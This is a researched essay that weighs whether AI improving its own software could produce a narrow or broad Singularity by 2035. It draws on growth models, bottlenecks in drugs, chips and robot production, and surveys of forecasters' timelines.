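The philosopher David Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind rely on implausible assumptions about growth. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas get harder to find, that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that physical resources limit growth. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in what computers can do. He thinks advocates of long-term accelerating growth need very strong evidence, because such growth would be extraordinary.

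Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 20 times over the same period, while research effort doubled only a little over four times, which makes r about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of 5 and 7 for hardware. If each doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of researchers working on chips, progress would have accelerated even as it got harder.

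Thorstad is right that research gets harder, but the standard model already accounts for this with the parameter β. Whether research keeps accelerating depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The figures for chips are also too favourable, because research spending buys equipment as well as labour. A software loop can multiply only the labour, and the returns to labour alone must be lower.

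His point about slow parts is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that runs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing, a thousandfold reduction in one would almost halve the total. Growth would spurt, then stop until AI learned to improve the other process too. They expect something like this because AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a model run faster on a given chip, and less with inventing a new kind of model.

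Davidson and other economists found in 2026 that automation could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks, if it spread quickly enough through both software and hardware research. Their finding doesn't show that automation will spread that quickly, because nobody has good data on which parts of research will resist automation, or for how long.

Thorstad's comparison of computing power with ability depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of Elo points a year while their computing power grew exponentially, which looks like a poor return. But Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a constant yearly gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a given opponent. We can't tell from either measure how much more research an improved AI could do, which is what the feedback loop depends on.

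Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof concerns the hypothesis that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The claim about 2035 requires less. AI improving ten times as fast as now for a year or two would be enough for a narrow Singularity, even if growth then stopped.

### How much better software could get

Software on a fixed stock of chips can't improve forever, so r must eventually fall below 1. The important question is how far away that point is when human-level AI arrives. At r = 1.39, software must improve 370-fold before progress becomes ten times as fast, and at r = 1.2 it must improve 100,000-fold.

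Comparing AI with the brain gives a rough idea of how much more efficient training could become. Eth and Davidson assume that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so thirty years of human learning would take about 10²⁴. When they wrote, the largest training runs were already using nearly 10²⁶ operations, about a hundred times as many. If training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will reach 10²⁸ in about 2028. Human-level AI trained at that scale would be ten thousand times less efficient than a brain, so training efficiency could double 13 times just by catching up. That would be enough for the 17-month example but not for a tenfold speed-up at r = 1.2.

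This comparison could be wrong in either direction. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the calculation leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with. On the other hand, there is no reason to think the brain is the most efficient learner possible.

Ord lists several ceilings that AI could reach well before any ultimate limit on intelligence. Neural networks may be far from the best possible method, so even a perfect one would fall short of what the chips allow. The available data may contain too little information about some subjects, especially skills that people don't put into words. Some individual improvements also have an obvious ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

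A ceiling may also apply to some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. An AI that got rapidly better at optimising code could keep accelerating AI research while its judgement in medicine or management hardly changed. The resulting systems might disappoint anyone expecting a general superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think that any acceleration in the near future is more likely to be confined to software, mathematics and other easily checked work. They add that it might spread beyond these fields, for example if a system built to win benchmarks discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

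### The length of a generation

Each generation of AI takes time, because a company has to design, train and test a new system before it can help develop the next one. The standard model leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous.

Ord shows that growth without limit in a finite time requires two things. The generation times must shrink quickly enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Neither can make up for the other. If the generations last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length is infinite, and even very large gains in each one won't produce infinite growth by any particular date. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the same small gain every time is enough.

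Suppose the first generation after human-level AI takes 12 months and each later one takes 30% less time. The generations last 12, 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months, and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into

12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

If the first generation began at the end of 2030, the series would end in the spring of 2034. If no generation could take less than three months, the first four would be unaffected and finish after about 30 months, but every later one would take three months. Only nine would be complete by the end of 2034, and 13 by the end of 2035.

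Whether 13 generations would amount to a Singularity depends on how much each one improves software. Software quality now doubles about every 4.5 months, so if every three-month generation doubled it, progress would be only one and a half times as fast as it is now. For progress to be ten times as fast, each generation would have to improve software a hundredfold. That is an enormous step, but a three-month floor doesn't rule out a narrow Singularity by 2035. With a three-week floor, each generation would need to improve software only about threefold to reach the same speed.

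Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero, and he finds it quite plausible that AI progress would go through several phases. It would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, generations would get shorter and the growth rate would rise. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher, steady rate. Finally, AI would approach some ceiling and progress would level off. The acceleration would therefore be temporary, but the claim about 2035 could still be true if the higher growth rate is high enough and the transition to it takes less than five years.

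### Can training runs get shorter?

The most obvious lower limit on the generation time is the length of a training run, which can now be three months or more. Developers could choose a shorter run, but on the same chips, a run a third as long performs a third as many calculations. They would then need software three times as efficient just to reach the same ability.

Eth and Davidson suggest dividing each gain in training efficiency between shorter runs and more capable systems. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut its runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a more capable system. If the first run took two months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 25% less, they would fit into eight months.

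However, efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to improve the next system. Shortening a generation by 30% without losing ability takes about half a doubling in efficiency. At today's pace, a 12-month generation yields more than two and a half doublings, so most of the gain remains for improving the next system. A ten-week generation yields only about half a doubling, all of which would be needed to shorten the run. Generations can keep shrinking below that length only if research has already become faster than it is today. Eth and Davidson accept that keeping r above 1 might be incompatible with making every run shorter.

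Companies can also improve a model without training a new one, by giving it better tools, changing how they organise groups of copies, or training the existing model further on particular skills. Some of these changes take seconds. Ord doubts that they could go far by themselves, because an agent that keeps redesigning its own tools still runs on the same model. But they would let progress continue between training runs, so some improvements could take less than three months. Modelling by Davidson suggests that the need for training would make the period between automated research and strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long. Tripling the 17 months in the earlier example would give 51 months, which is still within five years.

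### How strong the loop is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether AI can already accelerate its own progress without more staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is necessary for an intelligence explosion through software alone, but not sufficient.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale of AI ability. On past data, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The number of times training efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, called r, is estimated at about 1, because both have been growing roughly threefold a year. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs twice as much research effort as the last. To keep up the pace, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling must double the effort going into the next, which requires about 15% more research productivity per point.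 Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The measured gain is smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have required roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

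The true figure may well be lower still. If computing power stays fixed, even a real fourfold gain in labour might make research only 1.6 times as fast, which would be about 3% per point.

But the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anson Ho's estimate that AI software as a whole improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. In the same calculation, that rate would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below their 9% estimate of the gain per point. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so recent points may have added more. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and describe it as a first draft.

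A software loop below the threshold still speeds up progress as long as companies keep adding chips and people. It could also combine with a financial loop, in which better AI brings in revenue or investment to pay for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Together, the two loops could be self-sustaining even if neither is alone. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect loops through the wider economy to be slower, and they have not yet estimated what it would take for the combined loops to sustain themselves.

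Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August shows how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. The pace has increased on at least one measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete. Chan and colleagues note that it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three since 2024. Something other than AI's own research, such as better training methods devised by people, probably started the faster trend, because it began before AI was of much measurable help to engineers. If AI's research had caused the change, it would be the clearest sign that AI was speeding up its own development. Ord also points out that a system that never failed at the routine computer work in METR's tests would have an infinite time horizon but could still be less creative than a person or slower to learn.

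Ord also warns against reading too much into a short period of rising growth rates. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but continuing that pattern would never make it infinite. A few months of data also can't show how long a trend will last. He suggests governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training of new models and the reinforcement learning that follows.

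## How quickly the physical world could follow

A software loop could run entirely in existing data centres. A Singularity in the broad sense also needs new medicines, machines, factories and power stations, and much of the time needed to produce these goes to building, testing and waiting. If automated research began at the end of 2030 and made AI progress ten times faster by the spring of 2032, as in the 17-month example, the rest of the economy would have just over three and a half years to catch up before the end of 2035.

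### One drug, from idea to patient

Benjamin Jones sets out the steps in designing a cancer drug in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Researchers identify a mutation that drives the cancer, work out how the affected protein behaves, and look for a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects. Then they test the compound in cells, animals and people. Durations vary greatly between drugs, but these are typical:

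| Step | Rough time now | What much faster thinking would change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a compound | 4 years | A great deal, although cells still take days or weeks to grow |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 year | Little, because harm takes time to appear |
| Three phases of human trials | 6 years | The choice of drug and patients, but not how long the disease takes to respond |
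| Regulatory review | 1 year | The paperwork on both sides |

If AI made the first step ten times faster and didn't speed up the others, developing the drug would take 8.4 years instead of 12. A project that started at the end of 2030 would finish in the spring of 2039.

The later steps can also go much faster, as the Covid-19 vaccines showed. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, gave it to the first volunteer in March and had American authorisation in December. Companies overlapped steps that they normally take in order, and governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was also spreading so fast that a few months were enough to compare infections in the vaccine and placebo groups. But researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia would have to wait years for the untreated patients to decline.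 An AI might find a blood test that predicts the decline, but regulators would want evidence that the prediction was reliable.

Long clinical trials would delay the drugs that faster research produces, but wouldn't necessarily limit how many succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that only half failed, the same number of trials would yield five times as many new drugs, though each trial would take just as long. Medicine might then advance very fast from the late 2030s, too late to support the claim about 2035.

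Better design alone is unlikely to improve the success rate that much. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, won its creators a Nobel Prize. But Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, doubts that it will make cancer drug discovery ten times faster, because so many experimental steps follow. He also describes GNoME, another DeepMind system, which proposed about ten times as many stable materials as researchers already knew, though someone still has to make each one and find out whether it is useful.

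### Chips, memory and power

Better chips would help AI research directly, but Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually have to wait for years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. Design is the easiest part to speed up. An existing plant can make a new chip, although an advanced chip typically takes about three months to produce. If an AI designed a better chip in January 2031 and the first version worked, customers could have it before the end of that year.

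Making many more chips requires new plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. In Taiwan, its plants take around two years to build. Plants begun in January 2031 would open between early 2033 and mid-2034. At these speeds, only Taiwan could open a second round of plants by the end of 2035.

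Some of the time it takes to build a factory is avoidable. Denain and Rivière's study for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), reports that Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while comparable projects outside China typically take two years or more. This gap suggests that permits, contracts and coordination often matter more than physical limits such as how fast concrete sets, and a fast AI could help with all three. Chip plants are harder to build quickly than car plants because they need extremely clean rooms and machines from very few suppliers. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

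Suppliers of memory and power equipment were struggling to meet demand before anyone had human-level AI. Before 2026 began, the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the fast memory for AI chips that they would produce that year, and Micron expected supplies to stay tight afterwards. In December 2025, the turbine maker GE Vernova had orders for gas-fired power equipment stretching into 2029. Higher prices will encourage these companies to expand, but a developer that wanted far more computing power in 2031 would depend on memory plants and turbine factories that companies had decided to build years earlier.

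### Robots that build robots

The supply of workers also limits how quickly an economy can grow, because a country that doubled its factories overnight would have nobody to staff the new ones. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that human-level AI would remove this limit. An AI that could do every remote job would already need spatial reasoning and real-time control, so he expects that it could also operate robots. Factories could then build the robots that staff them. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

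To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. For example, if one industry's machines and buildings produce their own value in 17 months, after subtracting the cost of materials and repairs, and its owners put everything into more machines, the industry doubles about once a year. Assuming no new technology, Binder estimates that the whole economy would also double in about a year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time without those delays would be 20 months.

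These doubling times are for an economy that is already automated. Binder models the transition to such an economy separately and finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Overall production would also take several years to double. If the transition began at the end of 2030, electricity generation would double by around the end of 2034 and would be nearly three times its starting level a year later. That would be very fast, but still far from the weekly or monthly doublings some people associate with a Singularity.

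Denain and Rivière reach broadly similar timescales by looking instead at how quickly people have expanded production before. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and government money. The world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The tightest constraint they find is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb.

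Moving the surge to the end of 2030 would give similar numbers by the end of 2033. Ten million robots working day and night would put in as many hours as 42 million people on a 40-hour week, which is over three times the number of Americans who work in manufacturing but only about 1% of the world's workforce. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots, so growth could be faster after the first few years. However, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person can plan a weld sooner, but that does not make the robot's arms move faster or the metal cool more quickly.

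Some advocates expect much shorter doubling times eventually. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines build products atom by atom. The first phase needs no robots, so it could begin almost as soon as human-level AI arrived. Weekly doubling would probably come in the last phase. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a few days, so physics allows such rapid growth, but nobody has built an industrial machine that reproduces like that.

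In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the age of foraging, every thousand years after the invention of farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 250 times faster in the first transition and 67 times faster in the second. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two jumps are a very small sample, and they do not show whether or when another will come.

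### What the slowest task allows

Many economists doubt that fast progress in some tasks will make the whole economy grow rapidly. Suppose an island has 100 workers, and each unit of output takes 75 hours of office work and 25 hours of manual work. AI then does all the office work for almost nothing. If every office worker learns a manual job, the island has 100 manual workers instead of 25, and output rises fourfold. If only a third of them do, output doubles. In either case, a smarter AI can't raise output further unless it also helps with the manual work.

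Binder uses the same arithmetic to argue that bottlenecks would hardly matter. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the last few tasks. The island's limit is lower only because people still have to do a quarter of the work there. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much work AI and robots would leave for people, and for how long.

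Benjamin Jones's model of research allows tasks to make up for each other to some extent. Let u be the share of today's research spending that goes on tasks AI can't do, and let θ be a negative number that measures bottlenecks, which are stronger the further it is below zero. His results imply that an AI with infinite productivity at everything else would multiply the rate of progress by

(1/u)^((θ − 1)/θ).

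If tasks can't replace each other at all, the exponent is 1, and a u of a quarter gives the island's factor of four. At θ = −1, the exponent is 2, and the same u gives a factor of 16. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote found a typical θ of about −1 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But it measured how research depends on the people in a team, and machines may combine differently.

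The table uses θ = −1 and Jones's assumption that a third of research spending goes on things other than people, such as equipment and materials. Jones gives several of the figures, and the rest follow from the same formula.

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Maximum speed-up if AI also removes every limit from equipment and materials | Maximum speed-up if half of those limits remain |
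|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| 100% | no limit | 36 times |

Jones concludes that AI needs to take over about half of human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration becomes possible, however good it is at the tasks it does. By the same formula, the threshold is nearly 80% if half the limits from equipment remain. Human-level AI could do all the intellectual tasks, but research also includes handling samples, treating patients and repairing instruments.

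The model measures progress per dollar of research spending, not per year. It can therefore represent a laboratory moving money from cheap tasks to scarce ones, but not a five-year trial that no amount of money would shorten. It also holds the research budget fixed, although a successful AI could pay for a much larger one.

Jones cites computers as evidence that bottlenecks strongly limit growth. Over about 50 years, the calculations a dollar buys have grown by a factor of around 10¹⁷, while the economy's overall productivity has only tripled. He adds that gains in research face further bottlenecks in the wider economy, because a breakthrough in batteries does little for restaurants or schools. The computer example is strong evidence about tools that do a few tasks extremely well, but much weaker evidence about a system that can do nearly all tasks. Jones's own model allows enormous gains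 when few tasks remain to be automated.

### Two models of explosive growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones of Stanford University and Tonetti, applies the idea of weak links to the whole American economy. They find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a discussion with Jones and Tonetti.

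Simulated growth depends heavily on how quickly automation spreads. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a result in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, enough to double the economy about every five and a half years. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% by then, which would cut the doubling time to a little over two and a half years or less. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that the large gains come late because growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. If human-level AI took over most of them in 2031, the same reasoning would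 allow growth to accelerate much earlier.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software speeds up research on chips, and better chips speed up research on software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

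In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that automating only 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to bring on explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because chip research has historically had much better returns. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity in the mathematical sense follows within six years. If that level of automation began at the end of 2030, the singularity would come by the end of 2036 on that timeline.

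These results assume that no task can become a bottleneck, which history gives some reason to doubt. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, yet income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Machines took over far more than 13% of the work people used to do, and growth didn't explode, presumably because spending and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, although fast enough automation could still overcome them. An economy only just past the threshold might also take many decades to explode.

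The six-year figure could be too long, since human-level AI could probably do far more than 5% of the tasks outside software. It could also be too short, because the simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits on building computers could slow the process. In a review of earlier models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automated research alone might not. This finding supports Binder's emphasis on robots.

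### Half a century of progress by 2035

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the optimistic case for medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He accepts that cells, animals and trials set limits, and he suggested that economists study the "marginal returns to intelligence". But he thinks much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, such as gene editing, and that more talent could produce many more of them. He also thinks better measurement and simulation would reduce the number of slow experiments. He argues that trials often take so long because the drugs being tested barely work, so a drug with a large, obvious effect could get through trials much sooner.

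If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2030, his fastest case would bring at least half a century of biological progress by the end of 2035. His forecast is more about discovery than about the medicines patients can get, so many of the resulting treatments might still be in trials at that point.

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse extend the argument to technology in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, because AI's contribution to research is growing hundreds of times faster than humans' contribution. If such a decade began at the end of 2030 and progress was steady, technology would advance as much in the five years to the end of 2035 as in the previous fifty. On most readings, that would qualify as a Singularity in the broad sense. Their argument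 requires either that AI research effort replace much of the experimentation or that robots do the experiments, and Jones's table shows how much depends on this.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that the last two move only as fast as people and institutions change. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until they redesigned the whole building around many small motors. Hospitals and courts have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there can kill people or deprive them of their freedom. On this view, AI in 2035 would be more capable and more common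 than now, and many people's jobs would consist largely of supervising it, but the largest economic effects would still be decades away.

Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new kind of machine, because companies already know how to employ people. Generative AI has also spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Binder's reply is good for remote office work, where an AI could take over an existing job without anyone rebuilding the office, but weaker for hospitals and factories, where someone has to accept legal responsibility or install equipment. He also argues that slow adoption would at worst delay the explosion by a few years, which he calls "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive. But a delay of a few years would be decisive for a forecast that runs only from 2030 to about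 2035.

Regulation might slow some countries more than others. Binder expects any state or country that bans robot factories to lose business to its neighbours, so explosive growth could begin in one permissive place while most of the world had changed little. A government that waived its rules could save years on permits, but its factories would still need turbines, chips and precision gears, many of them from countries that had kept their rules.

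## What forecasters expect and why most put the date later

Hardly any surveys ask people when they expect a Singularity. Many ask when AI will reach something like human level, and a few ask what would happen next. Working out how many forecasters consider 2035 unlikely means combining the two kinds of answer, which is hard because nearly every survey defines its milestones differently.

### When human-level AI might arrive

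The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May by a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and by a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting all kinds of events. Since 2016, AI Impacts has also asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal about arrival dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the fourth AI Impacts survey, which came out in September but dates from December 2024.

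At about the same time, 421 people filled in a questionnaire from the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses their answers. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and revise them. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, gives his own probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

| Who answered | What has to exist | Even odds by |
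|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, published researchers, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
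| AI Digest, volunteers, around the start of 2025 | The same | 2030 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 users, July 2026 | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a complicated model car, and does very well on academic questions and programming problems | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

These dates can shift by decades depending on how the question is asked. In the AI Impacts survey, the date for even odds that every task could be automated was 2042, but for every occupation it was 2098. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart, though differences in definition and wording may explain some of the gap.

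Forecasts also depend on who is asked. AI Digest and AI Impacts ran surveys in the same winter with nearly the same definition, but their dates are 12 years apart. AI Digest recruited mostly through X and its own newsletter, so it probably attracted people who already expected rapid progress. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers, and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

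The Forecasting Research Institute's definition has requirements that matter little for a narrow Singularity. The system must be a product on sale, and forecasters predict when most of the panel will agree that it qualifies. An AI company could automate its own research with a private system years before then. A system that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at law or therapy wouldn't qualify either.

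80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, explains that Metaculus's definition is too hard in one respect and too easy in others. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so requiring a system to assemble a model car might delay the date. But a system could pass every part of the test and still be unable to do most remote jobs or have new scientific ideas. The review also suggests that people who forecast AI on Metaculus may be unusually interested in it.

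### The chance of arrival by 2035

A forecast can have a median date well after 2035 and still give AGI some chance of arriving by then. The median expert on the institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by the end of 2035 is somewhat lower. The same rough arithmetic has the overall chance reaching 50% in about 2057.

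The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were less doubtful. In the 2023 round, their combined answers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 26% by 2035. The next round moved the 50% date five years earlier, so its figure for 2035 is probably around 30%. Metaculus forecasters and AI Digest's volunteers think arrival by 2035 is more likely than not.

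The earliest dates come from a survey this month by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. AGI here means a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those surveyed, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so about two-thirds put its arrival no later than late 2031.

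These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, and the sample is small. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. More than half of the researchers said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said this while also saying that AGI was already here or no more than five years away. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may have had different systems in mind for different questions.

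### What researchers expect to follow

The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked about something very close to a five-year lag. Respondents judged the argument that, if AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 9% thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 20% thought it likely, 24% gave it about even odds, 24% thought it unlikely and 23% thought it quite unlikely.

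If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range, the average is 44%. Researchers were therefore divided about a rapid Singularity in the broad sense. But the question was whether feedback *could* have this effect, and someone might accept that while doubting that it would.

Researchers gave lower answers when asked for the probability of the event itself. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological improvement within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, and a 10% chance of machines becoming vastly better than people at everything in that time. In 2022, the median researcher gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within thirty years of that point. A straight line between 20% at two years and 80% at thirty gives about 26% at five years.

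Respondents weren't asked for the chance of a broad Singularity by 2035, but their answers allow a crude estimate. The 2023 figures put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030 at about 16%. Multiplying that by a 26% to 44% chance of a rapid speed-up gives 4% to 7%. Later arrivals with shorter lags would add about two percentage points, keeping the total below 10%. The 2024 dates would raise it somewhat. On this estimate, the typical published researcher would call a broad Singularity by 2035 unlikely, mainly because they expect human-level AI to arrive too late. The same person might give nearly even odds that a rapid speed-up would follow once it arrived.

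Alexander expects AGI fairly soon, but he thinks it may take years to be widely used. He gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2045. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. If the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, his estimates put the chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2035 at a little under one in five. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blanks in his model, because nobody knows how research would progress when talent is far more plentiful than computing power.

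### A small test of the narrow sense

Almost nobody has surveyed forecasters about the narrow sense. The nearest attempt is a pilot in which METR (2025) asked eight people experienced in AI forecasting or technical AI research, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. Progress would count as tripling if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

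The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. A threefold acceleration is much smaller than the tenfold one in the earlier examples, but the deadline was also much sooner than 2035. Superforecasters raised their estimate to 18% when asked to suppose that AI already did better than people at open-ended, month-long research projects, while experts raised theirs only to 20.5%. When asked instead to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

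The experts, then, think replacing researchers is the hard part and acceleration would probably follow. Eighteen people are too few to show what forecasters in general believe, and METR warns that some of the averages are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

The two groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. The median superforecaster gave each of the survey's extreme events, such as global energy use doubling within a year, less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress had become three or even ten times faster, but a gap remained. Many experts thought such an acceleration implied AGI, which they expected to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters were split on whether it did, and doubted that AGI would overcome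 the technical and physical barriers so quickly.

### Fast AI and ordinary growth

Economists are similarly sceptical about a Singularity in the broad sense. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median person in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, a little faster than official forecasts.

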